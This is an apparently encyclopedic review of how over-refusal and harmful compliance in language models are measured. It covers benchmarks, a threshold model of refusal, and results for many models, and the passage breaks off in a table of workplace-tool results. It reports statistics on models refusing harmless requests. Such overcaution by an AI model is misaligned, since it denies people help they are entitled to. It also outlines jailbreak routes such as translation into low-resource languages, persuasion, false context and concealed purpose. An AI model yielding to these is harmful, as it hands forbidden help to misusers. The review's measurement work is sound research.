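# Over-refusal and resistance to manipulation in language models: is there a measured trade-off?

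## The two errors and how they are measured

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can produce an answer to almost any question, so their developers train them to refuse some requests. A trained model can make two errors. It may refuse a harmless request, which researchers call over-refusal, or it may give help that its safety policy forbids, which is harmful compliance.

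Over-refusal mostly affects requests whose wording or topic resembles something harmful. A common example, which *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) also uses, is a programmer who asks how to kill a Python process, meaning how to stop a running program. This is a benign look-alike request because it is harmless but contains the word "kill". An example of harmful compliance is a model helping a scientist write up a study so that readers will not notice an awkward result. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) describes a test of eight models on requests for help with misconduct. On 13 requests whose stated goal was to mislead others, the models refused only 44.2% of the time.

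A model could avoid all harmful compliance by refusing every request, or all over-refusal by refusing none. Between these extremes, it is less obvious whether making a model less likely to refuse a programmer's harmless request also makes it easier to misuse. Someone who wants forbidden help can also manipulate the model by presenting the request so that the model misjudges it. A model that handles plain requests well may still misjudge manipulative ones.

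### Scoring harmless look-alikes

The usual test for over-refusal is a list of harmless questions that sound harmful. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 handwritten ones, 25 for each of ten ways a safe question can resemble an unsafe one. Some use a word with two meanings, as in executing a plan. Others apply a violent verb to a harmless target (weeds in a garden), set the violence in a video game, or ask for the private details of a fictional character. The over-refusal rate is the share of these prompts that the model refuses.

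A model that answers everything would get a perfect score on the safe questions, so Röttger and colleagues added 200 clearly unsafe ones. They wrote these by changing as few words as possible in the safe questions, so that, for example, killing a Python process became killing a person. Each model therefore gets a score for each set, and neither score is very informative without the other.

The over-refusal rate depends on what counts as a refusal. Röttger and colleagues sorted replies into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal, such as a reply that objects to "killing time" at an airport and then suggests ways to do it. Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of the user's message), fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. Its over-refusal rate is therefore 38% or almost 60%, depending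 on whether partial refusals count. Automatic scoring adds further errors. A search for stock refusal phrases put GPT-4's over-refusal rate at 13.2%, while human readers put it at 6.4%. One reply that the search wrongly counted as a refusal was about disposing of a dead hamster and opened by saying sorry.

An average can also hide which kinds of questions a model refuses. GPT-4 fully refused 16 of the 250 safe questions, and 13 of those 16 asked for private details of fictional characters. Röttger and colleagues remark that OpenAI may have wanted its model to be this cautious about privacy, even if that led to some needless refusals.

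Developers now run private tests of the same two-sided kind. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (the safety document that accompanies the release) gives an over-refusal rate of 0.09% without a system prompt. For harmful prompts, it gives a harmless response rate, which is the share of prompts where the model's response did not facilitate the harm. This is a looser requirement than refusal, since a model can meet it by discussing the subject and leaving out the dangerous part.

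### Scoring attacks

Testing a model against manipulation takes more steps, which Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) describe in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. The tester starts with a set of base harmful prompts and transforms each one, for instance by adding text or rewording it. The target model responds, and a person or program judges whether the response gives the forbidden help. The tester then combines these judgments into an attack success rate.

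Attack success rate literally means the share of attack attempts that obtain harmful compliance, but many papers use the term for the share of harmful goals for which at least one attempt worked. The two figures can differ greatly. As Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, if each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 1%, that chance is about 60% after 90 attempts, though the attack has not improved.

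Anthropic's system card reports a real case from tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. The attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Against Claude Opus 5 with reasoning on and no added safeguards, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, and 13 of the 40 scenarios had at least one success. If every attempt had carried the same 0.56% chance, about 27 scenarios would have had at least one. The successes were therefore concentrated in a minority of scenarios, which is clear only when both figures are reported.

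The choice of judge can affect the measured success rate even more than the counting method. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small models. One attack translated the harmful request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu. A judge that only looked for refusal phrases gave this attack a success rate of 96.0%, while a language model that graded how specific and convincing the answers were gave it 2.7%. Many of the supposed successes were failures. In one set of 50 final responses, 31 only translated the request back into English. A more accurate judge can also mislead. Chouldechova and colleagues work through an example in which two systems both give in to half of all attacks and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. Because the judge overcounts successes for one system and undercounts them for the other, the measured rates are 60% and 46%.

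They also object to some of the prompts. A widely used set of 160 "harmful" prompts includes a request for tips on using adult dating apps, and they found that only one of its ten prompts on political activities clearly broke OpenAI's policy. Harmless prompts labeled as harmful are worse than ordinary noise when measuring a trade-off. A model that over-refuses gets credit for safety when it refuses them, so the data will show a trade-off that the test itself created.

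### Plain requests, false context and persuasion

The phrase "harmful request" covers three kinds of input, which many studies pool. The simplest is a plainly harmful request, which states what the person wants without disguise. All 200 unsafe questions in XSTest are of this kind, and each is a single English sentence. A high refusal rate on them suggests that a model will refuse people who ask plainly, but it is little evidence of how the model will respond to anyone else.

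False context is an untrue claim about who is asking or why, which the model cannot check. It works best on dual-use requests, which have both a plausible legitimate use and a plausible harmful one. In an example that *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) takes from OpenAI, a shopkeeper asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. Refusing the shopkeeper is over-refusal, but a thief can type the same sentence, and the text alone cannot distinguish the two. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users react to refusals, labels requests "ambiguous" if they could reasonably be read either way. Most benchmarks classify such requests as either benign or harmful.

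A persuasion attack tries to argue or pressure a model into fulfilling a request it would otherwise refuse. The person doesn't have to hide their goal. Nguyen and colleagues gave their models the same 50 harmful requests in plain and persuasive versions. Under the stricter judge, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 36% for Qwen3-8B and from 0% to 22% for Llama 2. This comparison somewhat overstates the effect of persuasion, because the persuasive score takes the best of five versions of each request. Still, the two models had identical scores on the plain requests and differed by 14 points on the persuasive ones.

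Scores that pool different kinds of jailbreak attempts are easy to find. Microsoft's *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024), a report on a family of small models, includes a single "jailbreak" score. It is based on conversations in which the user presses the model over several turns or poses hypothetical scenarios, some of which include a claimed research purpose. A model could improve its score by resisting repeated pressure better or by trusting stated purposes less, and a reader could not tell which had happened.

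### A threshold model of refusal

The mathematics of signal detection theory helps to distinguish these things. The theory describes an observer who reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold (*Sensitivity or Criterion*, 2026).

Suppose that a model gives every request a suspicion score and refuses when the score is above a threshold t. The scores are noisy: requests of one type scatter around their mean in a normal distribution with variance 1. Benign look-alikes have mean 0 and plainly harmful requests have mean d, so d measures discrimination, or how well the model tells the two apart. Manipulation makes a harmful request look less suspicious and lowers its mean from d to d − m. Call m the framing shift. Writing Φ(x) for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, the three error rates are:

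- over-refusal: 1 − Φ(t)
- harmful compliance with plain requests: Φ(t − d)
- harmful compliance with manipulated requests: Φ(t − d + m)

The table starts from a middling model and changes one or two quantities at a time.

| Case | d | m | t | Over-refusal | Plain harmful compliance | Manipulated harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 50% |
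| Higher threshold | 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.6% | 31% | 84% |
| Higher threshold, better discrimination | 5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 16% |
| Starting threshold, smaller framing shift | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 16% |

With d and m fixed, raising the threshold t nearly eliminates over-refusal but makes the model comply with more harmful requests, both plain and manipulated. Every increase in t has both effects, so a trade-off is certain. Compliance rises faster for manipulated requests because they initially cluster at the threshold. For a small initial increase in t, each percentage-point drop in over-refusal comes with a rise of about one point in compliance with plain harmful requests and about three points with manipulated ones, so a developer who tests only plain requests would measure about a third of the rise that occurs with manipulated ones.

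The last two rows show improvements without a trade-off. With d at 5, all three rates are better than at the starting point. With m cut to 0.5, manipulated compliance falls from 50% to 16% and the other two rates don't change. For given values of d and m, moving t takes the model along a curve of possible error combinations, called the frontier. Better discrimination or a smaller framing shift moves the frontier so that one error can fall without the other rising.

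The thief in the shop is the limiting case, in which m equals d. The manipulated request then has the same mean as an innocent one, so the model complies with both equally often. Each percentage point cut from over-refusal therefore adds one percentage point to compliance with manipulated requests.

The fourth row also makes m look easier to reduce than it may be. A model could resist false context by distrusting all stated purposes, but it would then refuse the honest shopkeeper more often too, and over-refusal would rise above 6.7%. The value of m also varies. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* changed the stated goal of those 13 requests from misleading others to improving the document, and refusal fell from 44.2% to 41%, a difference small enough to be chance. The value can even be negative, as in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026), which reports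 that claims of legal authority increased refusal.

The same formulas can be inverted to estimate d and t from measured rates. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, estimate d as z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses, F is its over-refusal rate and z is the inverse of Φ. The threshold t is −z(F). Applying these formulas to the full-refusal rates that Röttger and colleagues measured gives the following values.

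| Model on XSTest | Refuses safe | Refuses unsafe | d | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 38% | 99.5% | 2.9 | 0.3 |
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 14% | 97.5% | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 23.5% | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Mistral 7B, safety prompt | 9.6% | 87.5% | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 97.5% | 3.5 | 1.5 |

Removing Llama 2's system prompt changed its threshold and left d almost the same. GPT-4 refuses the same share of unsafe questions as Llama 2 without a system prompt but fewer than half as many safe ones, so it distinguishes safe from unsafe questions better. The safety prompt clearly lowered Mistral's threshold, but the computed d also rose. Some of that rise may be chance, because Mistral's initial over-refusal rate is based on two refusals out of 250, and some may come from the assumption that both groups of requests are equally spread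 out.

Gupta and Tanwisuth applied the method on a larger scale, to 13 models under eight kinds of system prompt. The models differed widely in both d and threshold. Changing the prompt mostly moved a model's threshold. All 13 were more inclined to refuse under prompts that stressed refusing than under prompts that stressed answering, with an average threshold difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. For a model with a d of 2.4, switching from the refusing prompt to the answering prompt would cut over-refusal from 6.7% to 4.0% and raise the share of harmful requests it fails to refuse from 18% to 26%.

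Those results should be read with caution. Because of budget limits, the three newest models, including GPT-6 Astra, were tested on only 28 to 30 XSTest requests each. A small language model labelled the responses, and a human checker agreed with the final labels on 72 of 105 responses. Gupta and Tanwisuth also count a reply that offers only a safe alternative as a non-refusal, but Röttger and colleagues count it as a full refusal.

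The threshold model is an illustration, and nobody has shown that a language model computes a single suspicion score with normally distributed noise. It also allows only two outcomes, refusing or complying, while real models can answer in part, as OpenAI's safe-completion training encourages.

### Correlation across models and change within one

Much of the evidence for a trade-off compares different models. Cui and colleagues tested 32 models and found a rank correlation of 0.89 between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) also examines the two errors together, across several model families. A correlation across models does not necessarily show what will happen to one model when its developer makes it refuse less.

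The forecast holds if the models have similar discrimination but different thresholds. But models also differ in size, training data and age. Microsoft's report describes a trade-off across all the models it tested on XSTest, yet in its figures Llama 3 8B refused 81.5% of the unsafe questions and 2.4% of the safe ones, while Phi-3-medium refused 79% and 12.4%. Phi-3-medium therefore over-refused about five times as often while providing about the same protection. On the pooled jailbreak score, Phi-3-medium did slightly better, with harmful responses in 11.1% of cases, compared with 13.0% for Llama 3 8B.

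The opposite mistake is to miss a trade-off that exists within each model because discrimination has improved from one model to the next. If the first and third rows of the table of worked cases were an old model and a new one, the new model would be better on every error, and someone comparing the two would conclude that no trade-off exists. Yet if the new model's developer raised its threshold from 2.5 to 3.5, plain harmful compliance would go from 0.6% back up to 6.7%.

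To find out which quantity moved, a study has to change one model and measure three rates before and after. The over-refusal rate gives t, the rate of compliance with plain harmful requests then gives d, and the rate of compliance with manipulated versions of those requests gives m. Without the plain requests, d and m can't be separated, because for a given t, compliance with manipulated requests depends only on d − m. With t at 2.5, a model with d = 5 and m = 1.5 and a model with d = 4 and m = 0.5 both over-refuse 0.6% of the time and comply with 16% of manipulated requests, but the second complies with plain harmful requests about ten times as often.

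## Comparing many models on harmful and harmless prompts

Studies that compare many models usually measure only two of the three rates, over-refusal and compliance with plainly harmful requests. The first large one was OR-Bench, which Cui and colleagues posted in 2024 and published in 2025 at ICML, a machine-learning conference. They ranked 32 models by how often they refused toxic prompts and by how often they refused harmless ones, and found a rank correlation of 0.89 between the two orderings, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. With few exceptions, the models that refused toxic prompts most often also refused harmless prompts most often.

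### Building OR-Bench

Ordinary questions rarely trigger refusals, so testing for over-refusal takes harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Writing these by hand, as for XSTest, is slow. Cui and colleagues automated it with Mixtral 8x7B, an open model with few safety restrictions. The model first produced 2,000 toxic "seed" prompts in each of ten categories, such as violence, privacy and self-harm, then rewrote each seed as five prompts that should be harmless but might still trigger a refusal. For example, it rewrote a question about breaking into a house as one from somebody who has lost their house keys.

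Some of the rewrites were still harmful, so three judge models (GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro) voted on each prompt, and the majority decided. Mistral 7B, another lightly restricted model, then answered the prompts that failed the vote. If the judges found its answer safe, the prompt counted as harmless. This rule can count harmful prompts as harmless, since a small model may give a safe answer only because it doesn't know the dangerous one.

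The process produced 80,000 prompts labelled harmless, and 600 of the prompts it rejected became the toxic set. Newer models refused few of the 80,000, so Cui and colleagues also randomly selected a hard subset of about 1,000 from the prompts that at least three of six large models had refused.

### Where the models fell

The table gives rates for some of the 32 models. The last column counts every answer that was not a refusal, whether or not it was useful to someone with bad intentions.

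| Model | Refuses harmless, full set | Refuses harmless, hard subset | Answers toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | 52.9% | 99.8% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 9.0% | 91.0% | 1.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | – | 43.8% | 3.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.9% | 96.0% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | – | 3.0% | 30.0% |
| Mistral Large | 1.4% | 9.7% | 27.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, March 2023 | 34.7% | 57.4% | 5.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 | 2.4% | 38.4% | 7.9% |
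| GPT-3.5 Turbo, January 2024 | 0.9% | 12.7% | 37.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | – | 12.7% | 3.5% |

These scores are history. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and their developers have since released several generations of successors.

The early Claude models and Llama 2 were at one extreme, refusing nearly all of both the toxic prompts and the hard harmless ones. In a sample of 150 prompts of each kind that Cui and colleagues released, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 70B both score 0.5, the same as a program that refused everything. The Mistral models were near the other extreme.

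Over-refusal fell across the three GPT-3.5 releases while the share of toxic prompts answered rose, which looks like a trade-off, but the two changes came mostly from different updates. On the full set, the first update cut over-refusal by 32 percentage points and raised the share of toxic prompts answered by less than three. The second cut over-refusal by 1.5 points and raised toxic answers by 30. GPT-4 Turbo refused about as many hard harmless prompts as the last GPT-3.5 release but answered about a tenth as many toxic ones. In the threshold model, both have a t of about 1.1 on these prompts, but d is about 3.0 for GPT-4 Turbo and 1.4 for GPT-3.5.

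Newer models generally over-refused less than their predecessors, but some also answered many more toxic prompts. Between Llama 2 70B and Llama 3.1 70B, refusals of hard harmless prompts fell from 96% to 3%, while answers to toxic prompts rose from almost none to 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused fewer than half as many hard harmless prompts as Claude 3 Opus and answered only about one percentage point more of the toxic ones. Google's Gemini models were an exception to the general decline in over-refusal. Between Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro, refusals of hard harmless prompts rose from 9.7% to 88.0%, while answers to toxic prompts fell from 21.3% to 0.6%.

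### How much the 0.89 can support

The toxic prompts are plainly worded requests, so the correlation is not direct evidence about manipulation. Cui and colleagues compared their toxic set with AdvBench, an older list of harmful requests, and found that both ranked seven models in almost the same order (a rank correlation of 0.99). This makes the toxic scores more credible as a measure of how models treat plain requests, but neither set measures the framing shift m. That shift varies between models. Qwen3-8B and Llama 2 had equal scores on plain requests but different scores on persuasive versions, so the models that refuse the most plain requests are not necessarily the best at resisting manipulation.

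The hard subset has a different problem, because its prompts were chosen based on refusals by six models, including some of those being compared. Claude 3 Opus was one of the six, but the March 2023 release of GPT-3.5 was not. That GPT-3.5 release over-refused almost four times as often as Claude 3 Opus on the full set, but Claude 3 Opus over-refused far more on the hard subset. The ranking also reversed within the Llama 2 family, where only the 70B model was used for selection. Of the three sizes, it refused the fewest harmless prompts on the full set and the most on the hard subset. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that their selection method may explain the Llama reversal, and that the hard subset exaggerates refusal compared with normal use.

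Selecting the hard subset also concentrates labelling mistakes in it. In a human-checked sample, the judges passed 16% of toxic prompts as safe. Cui and colleagues estimate from this that about 1.8% of the prompts labelled harmless are actually toxic. Models refuse toxic prompts more often, so these are more likely to reach the hard subset. If at least three of the six selector models refused half of the mislabelled prompts and 5% of the truly harmless ones, toxic prompts would make up about 15% of the hard subset. A model that rightly refused them would get a worse over-refusal score, which would artificially strengthen the correlation.

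The judges were also tested, which may have lowered their refusal rates, since a model seems unlikely to refuse a prompt it has just called safe. Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of the judges, still refused 88% of the hard subset, but it had also helped select that subset, which pushes its refusal rate up. The choice of judges probably mattered more for Claude. Cui and colleagues tried Claude 3 Opus as a judge and dropped it because it called many more prompts toxic. It agreed with Llama 3 70B on only 56% of prompts, whereas GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B agreed on 82%. Some of Claude's measured over-refusal is therefore a disagreement about which requests are harmful.

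None of this seems to have created the correlation. Cui and colleagues published scores for 20 of the models on the full set, which was not selected using any model's refusals, and those scores have a rank correlation of 0.88 with refusal of toxic prompts. Labelling mistakes could affect the order of models that refuse only 1% or 2% of the full set, but they could not explain the large gap between those models and the ones that refuse 15% or more. The association was real for plain requests to models of that period.

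### RefusalBench and Youden's J

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, May 2026) tests newer models in one specialised field, computational protein design. (It is unrelated to *RefusalBench* (2025), which tests whether models decline questions they lack the information to answer.) The team gave 19 models 47 sets of three prompts, and each set poses the same task for three different proteins. The benign prompt concerns an ordinary human protein, the borderline prompt concerns a protein from a dangerous pathogen such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and the dual-use prompt concerns a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled pathogens. Another 15 prompts, which the team keeps private, openly seek a harmful result and give no medical or defensive reason, so any well-trained model should refuse them. Every model received each prompt five times.

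Weidener and colleagues summarise the results with Youden's J, which is the share of harmful prompts refused minus the share of harmless prompts refused. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0.

They calculate J in two ways, counting refusals of either the dual-use prompts or the 15 should-refuse prompts as correct. In both cases, false refusals are refusals of benign prompts.

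| Model | Refuses benign | Refuses dual-use | Refuses should-refuse | J, dual-use | J, should-refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96% | 0.13 | 0.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 100% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% | 0.04 | 0.09 |
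| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.3% | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 refused about 30 times as many benign prompts as xAI's Grok 4.20. Both refused every should-refuse prompt, so Kimi's extra refusals gave no measurable added protection against plainly harmful requests. However, Kimi refused more of the dual-use prompts, 95.3% compared with Grok's 81.7%.

Those dual-use refusals are debatable, because the prompts retain a legitimate research context and a scientist working on an antidote might send one. Weidener and colleagues still use the dual-use version of J for their main analysis. Gemini 3.1 Pro does poorly on that version and excellently on the should-refuse version because it seldom refused dual-use prompts outright. It gave partial, hedged help on 64% of them, which J treats the same as full help. The online *RefusalBench* leaderboard, run by Applied Scientific Intelligence,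 the company behind the paper, ranks models by the should-refuse version, so its figures don't match the paper's main ones.

J also combines discrimination with the threshold. In the threshold model with d at 3, J is 0.87 when t is 1.5 and 0.69 when t is 2.5, although discrimination is the same. Weidener and colleagues call the drop in J between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 a loss of calibration quality. But version 4.6 already refused all the dual-use prompts, so a lower threshold alone could only add false refusals. A fall in t of about 1.2 standard deviations would explain the whole change in benign refusals. On the leaderboard, Opus 4.8 refused 57% of benign prompts and still refused every should-refuse prompt, though two of the three judges had changed by then.

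The scores measure each service as a customer would use it, including any filter around the model. Anthropic's refusals of the should-refuse prompts were all content-filter blocks. The scores also depend on the system prompt. When Weidener and colleagues tried four other system prompts on a smaller set, refusal rates for the three non-Anthropic models they retested varied by 27 to 87 percentage points. A score near zero in the main test, where the system prompt asked for answers that were as complete as possible, may therefore be a poor guide to how the same model behaves in another product.

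### Does the correlation hold in newer data?

In RefusalBench, models that refuse more benign prompts also tend to refuse more should-refuse prompts (rank correlation 0.82) and more dual-use prompts (0.88), based on the published rates. These figures are rough because there are only 19 models, and four of them are Anthropic models that behave very similarly.

The link between safety and over-refusal also holds on new prompts across a wider range of subjects. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) tested 24 models on newly generated harmful and harmless prompts and reports that the link is strong. The published rates for 14 of the models give a rank correlation of 0.78. The study avoided OR-Bench's selection problem by using some models to choose the prompts and different ones for the final rankings. Two human annotators checked 200 of the harmless prompts, and both agreed with the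 benchmark's label on 99% of them. About half of the harmful prompts had surface changes that kept the harmful intent, which brings this test slightly closer to manipulation than OR-Bench, although rewording a request is different from giving a false reason for it or arguing with the model.

Despite this strong correlation, models that refuse similar shares of harmless prompts can differ greatly in how often they respond unsafely to harmful ones. Claude 4.5 and GPT-4o refused 3.2% and 3.9% of the harmless prompts, but gave unsafe responses to 6.8% and 32% of the harmful ones. Over-refusal fell from 32% to 3% between Claude 3.5 and Claude 4.5, while unsafe responses rose from 0.7% to 6.8%. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5, over-refusal rose from 3.9% to 7.2% and unsafe responses fell from 32% to 3.1%. Both changes are consistent with a shift in the threshold for refusing combined with better discrimination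 between harmful and harmless prompts, and discrimination improved more in OpenAI's models.

Two other comparisons from 2026 found no correlation. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* tested open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on OR-Bench's own prompts. It reports a correlation of −0.03 between over-refusal and harmful compliance. A strong trade-off would give a figure close to −1. The result depends heavily on Airavata, a small Indian model that did badly on both, refusing 41% of harmless prompts and complying with 12% of harmful ones. Without Airavata, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about −0.4. With Airavata included, the rank correlation, which limits the influence of one extreme model, is about −0.3.

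Noisy scoring may have weakened the relationship further. The scores from the study's two judge models had a correlation of 0.99 for over-refusal but only 0.36 for harmful compliance. If the differences between their scores were random errors, even a perfect trade-off would appear as a correlation of only about −0.6. The study is therefore weaker evidence that over-refusal and harmful compliance are independent than its headline figure suggests, though the association it found is still much weaker than the one Cui and colleagues found.

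*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) gave 72 models harmful and harmless instructions for a robot that looks after patients. Across all 72, the rank correlation between how often a model followed harmful instructions and how often it refused harmless ones was −0.10, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the seven Claude models it was −0.89, and among the seven Gemini models it was −0.82. We would expect this pattern if models from one developer were about equally good at telling harmful instructions from harmless ones and differed mainly in their threshold for refusing, while models from different developers differed in both. The correlations within each family are imprecise because they are based on only seven models, and the versions within a family differ in more than their thresholds.

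## The same task with a different stated purpose

When a benchmark's harmful and harmless prompts come from separate lists, it is hard to tell why a model refuses the harmful ones. They may be more technical or mention more alarming subjects, and a model could refuse them for those reasons, regardless of their purpose. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the task fixed and changes only the user's apparent purpose.

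The benchmark has 115 sets of prompts. Each set contains a benign version of a task, a malicious version, a dual-use version that leaves the purpose open, and four paraphrases of the dual-use version. In an invented example, the benign prompt is "How do I find my lost phone?", the malicious one is "How do I find my ex-partner's phone without their knowledge?" and the dual-use one is "How do I find a phone?" The sets cover seven kinds of harm, including fraud and misuse of private data, and six kinds of task, including explaining and troubleshooting.

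### What concealment gains

Someone with a harmful purpose has little reason to state it and can send the dual-use version of the task instead of the malicious one. If a model gives unsafe help more often on the dual-use version, the difference between the two rates estimates how much concealing the purpose raises the chance of getting unsafe help.

In the threshold model, the framing shift m is z(dual-use rate) − z(malicious rate). A model that responded unsafely to 10% of malicious prompts and 34% of dual-use prompts would have an m of about 0.9. If the prompts are not matched, some of that difference might come from the task's subject or difficulty.

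Honest people also send the dual-use version, so a model that gives less help on it will frustrate them as well as the people hiding something. The same prompt can therefore show both the benefit and the drawback of caution. The design doesn't cover outright lying, because a liar could send the benign version, which the model should answer in full.

### Three scores

GPT-5.4 wrote the prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked that each one had the intended purpose. Four computer science students then reviewed the sets and found that 97.8% of the dual-use prompts had plausible uses of both kinds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also graded the responses of the 20 models tested. It gave each response a harm score, which Uppaal and colleagues reduced to safe (1) or unsafe (0), and a helpfulness score, which they rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They combine these grades in three ways:

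- Mean Safety is the share of responses that are safe, averaged over the three versions.
- Triplet Safety is the share of sets in which the responses to all three versions are safe.
- Safety-gated helpfulness, which they call utility, is safety multiplied by helpfulness. An unsafe response scores 0 however helpful it is.

Two models can have the same Mean Safety and very different Triplet Safety. In this invented example, each model answers ten sets of three prompts and gives six unsafe responses.

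| | Unsafe on malicious | Unsafe on dual-use | Sets with a failure | Mean Safety | Triplet Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 80% | 70% |
| Model B | 0 | 6 | 6 | 80% | 40% |

Model A fails on both the malicious and dual-use versions of the same three tasks, so hiding the purpose doesn't raise the attacker's success rate. With Model B, hiding it raises that rate from 0% to 60%. Triplet Safety doesn't measure this increase directly. If Model A's malicious and dual-use failures fell on six different tasks, its Triplet Safety would be 40%, the same as Model B's, but hiding the purpose still wouldn't raise the success rate.

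A low utility score also doesn't show which of two errors a model is making, because flat refusals, which are safe but useless, and unsafe answers, which are useful but harmful, both score about 0.

### Results for 20 models

GPT-5.4 had the highest mean utility, 0.56, and the average was 0.42. These scores are better than they look, because a model can usually give little safe help with a malicious prompt. A model that helped perfectly with the benign and dual-use versions and gave no help with the malicious ones would score 0.67.

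GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had similar Mean Safety, but GPT-5.4 gave more useful help, with a mean utility of 0.56 compared with Llama's 0.37. GPT-5.4 also had higher Triplet Safety, so its failures affected fewer tasks.

Most of the utility lost on dual-use prompts came from unsafe answers rather than excessive caution. When a model answered both the benign and the dual-use version safely, the dual-use answer scored only 0.04 lower. Outright refusals made up about 2% of responses to dual-use prompts, and the rest fell into three types.

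| Type of answer to a dual-use prompt | Share of responses | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| High-level answer to the original question | 22% | 58% |
| Concrete answer to a safer version of the question | 54% | 19% |
| Direct answer to the original question | 22% | 52% |

High-level answers were unsafe at least as often as direct ones. Uppaal and colleagues explain that an answer without instructions can still reveal how something works or where it is weak. This matters for training that encourages partial answers, such as OpenAI's safe-completion training, because leaving out the steps may not make an answer safe. But the models chose their own type of answer, and they may have chosen high-level answers for the riskiest prompts. The low unsafe rate for reframed answers also follows partly from the definition, since an answer counts as reframed only if it moves to a safer task.

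Multiplying the shares by the unsafe rates suggests that about a third of responses to dual-use prompts were unsafe. Uppaal and colleagues don't publish the matching rate for malicious prompts, so their results don't yet show the gap between the two rates, though their design could measure it.

The true dual-use rate may be higher than a third. Human annotators also graded 120 responses from Llama 3.3 70B. On a scale from 0 to 3, Claude's harm scores averaged 0.71 points lower than theirs for dual-use prompts, but only 0.08 points lower for benign and malicious prompts. If Claude grades other models' responses just as leniently, a gap calculated from its grades would be too small.

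### Small changes in wording

A person who conceals their purpose can also choose how to word the request. The models responded to five wordings of each dual-use prompt. All five responses were safe in 53% of these sets, all five were unsafe in 21%, and the rest, 25%, were mixed. Someone who tried all five wordings would therefore get at least one unsafe response on about 47% of tasks. Some of the mixed results may be due to chance, because most of the models ran at settings that allow different answers to an identical prompt.

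The instability differed between models. GPT-5.4's utility varied by an average of 0.27 between the best and worst wording, but by only 0.08 when Uppaal and colleagues counted safe responses alone, so its variation came mainly from responses switching between safe and unsafe. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 the figures were 0.32 and 0.23, so rewording a question often changed how useful even its safe answers were, which an honest user would notice as inconsistent help.

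Uppaal and colleagues also tested whether the models had failed to recognise the risk. They showed each model the dual-use prompts it had answered unsafely and asked whether the right response was a full answer, a limited answer or a refusal. Some models mostly chose a full answer. GPT-5.4 more often chose a limited answer or a refusal, although it had originally given unsafe detail.

The threshold model doesn't account for this second kind of failure, because it assumes that a model refuses whenever a request looks suspicious enough. If a model can identify the risk when asked but doesn't act on it while answering, making it harder to deceive may not help much. Training it to apply its own judgment might reduce unsafe answers without increasing refusals of harmless requests. But asking a model directly may prompt it to look for risks it would otherwise miss, so the test probably overstates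 how much the model recognised when it first answered.

GPT-5.4, which wrote the benchmark's prompts, came first on utility, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which filtered the prompts and graded the answers, tied for second with Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. This could be a coincidence, but graders from other developers would make the ranking more credible. The benign prompts state a clearly legitimate purpose and, unlike those in XSTest or OR-Bench, aren't designed to look harmful, so good scores on them are weak evidence that a model avoids over-refusal.

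### Matched actions with workplace tools

A model that acts through software can use the same tool for a legitimate task or a harmful one. *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) gave 30 models simulated workplace tools and 11 pairs of requests. In one pair, the legitimate request is to pay an authorised invoice and the harmful one is to pay a bribe. Each model received every pair in five languages and under two system prompts, for a total of 110 legitimate and 110 harmful requests.

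| Model | Legitimate tasks completed, of 110 | Harmful requests carried out, of 110 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 110 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 61 | 0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 106 | 57 |
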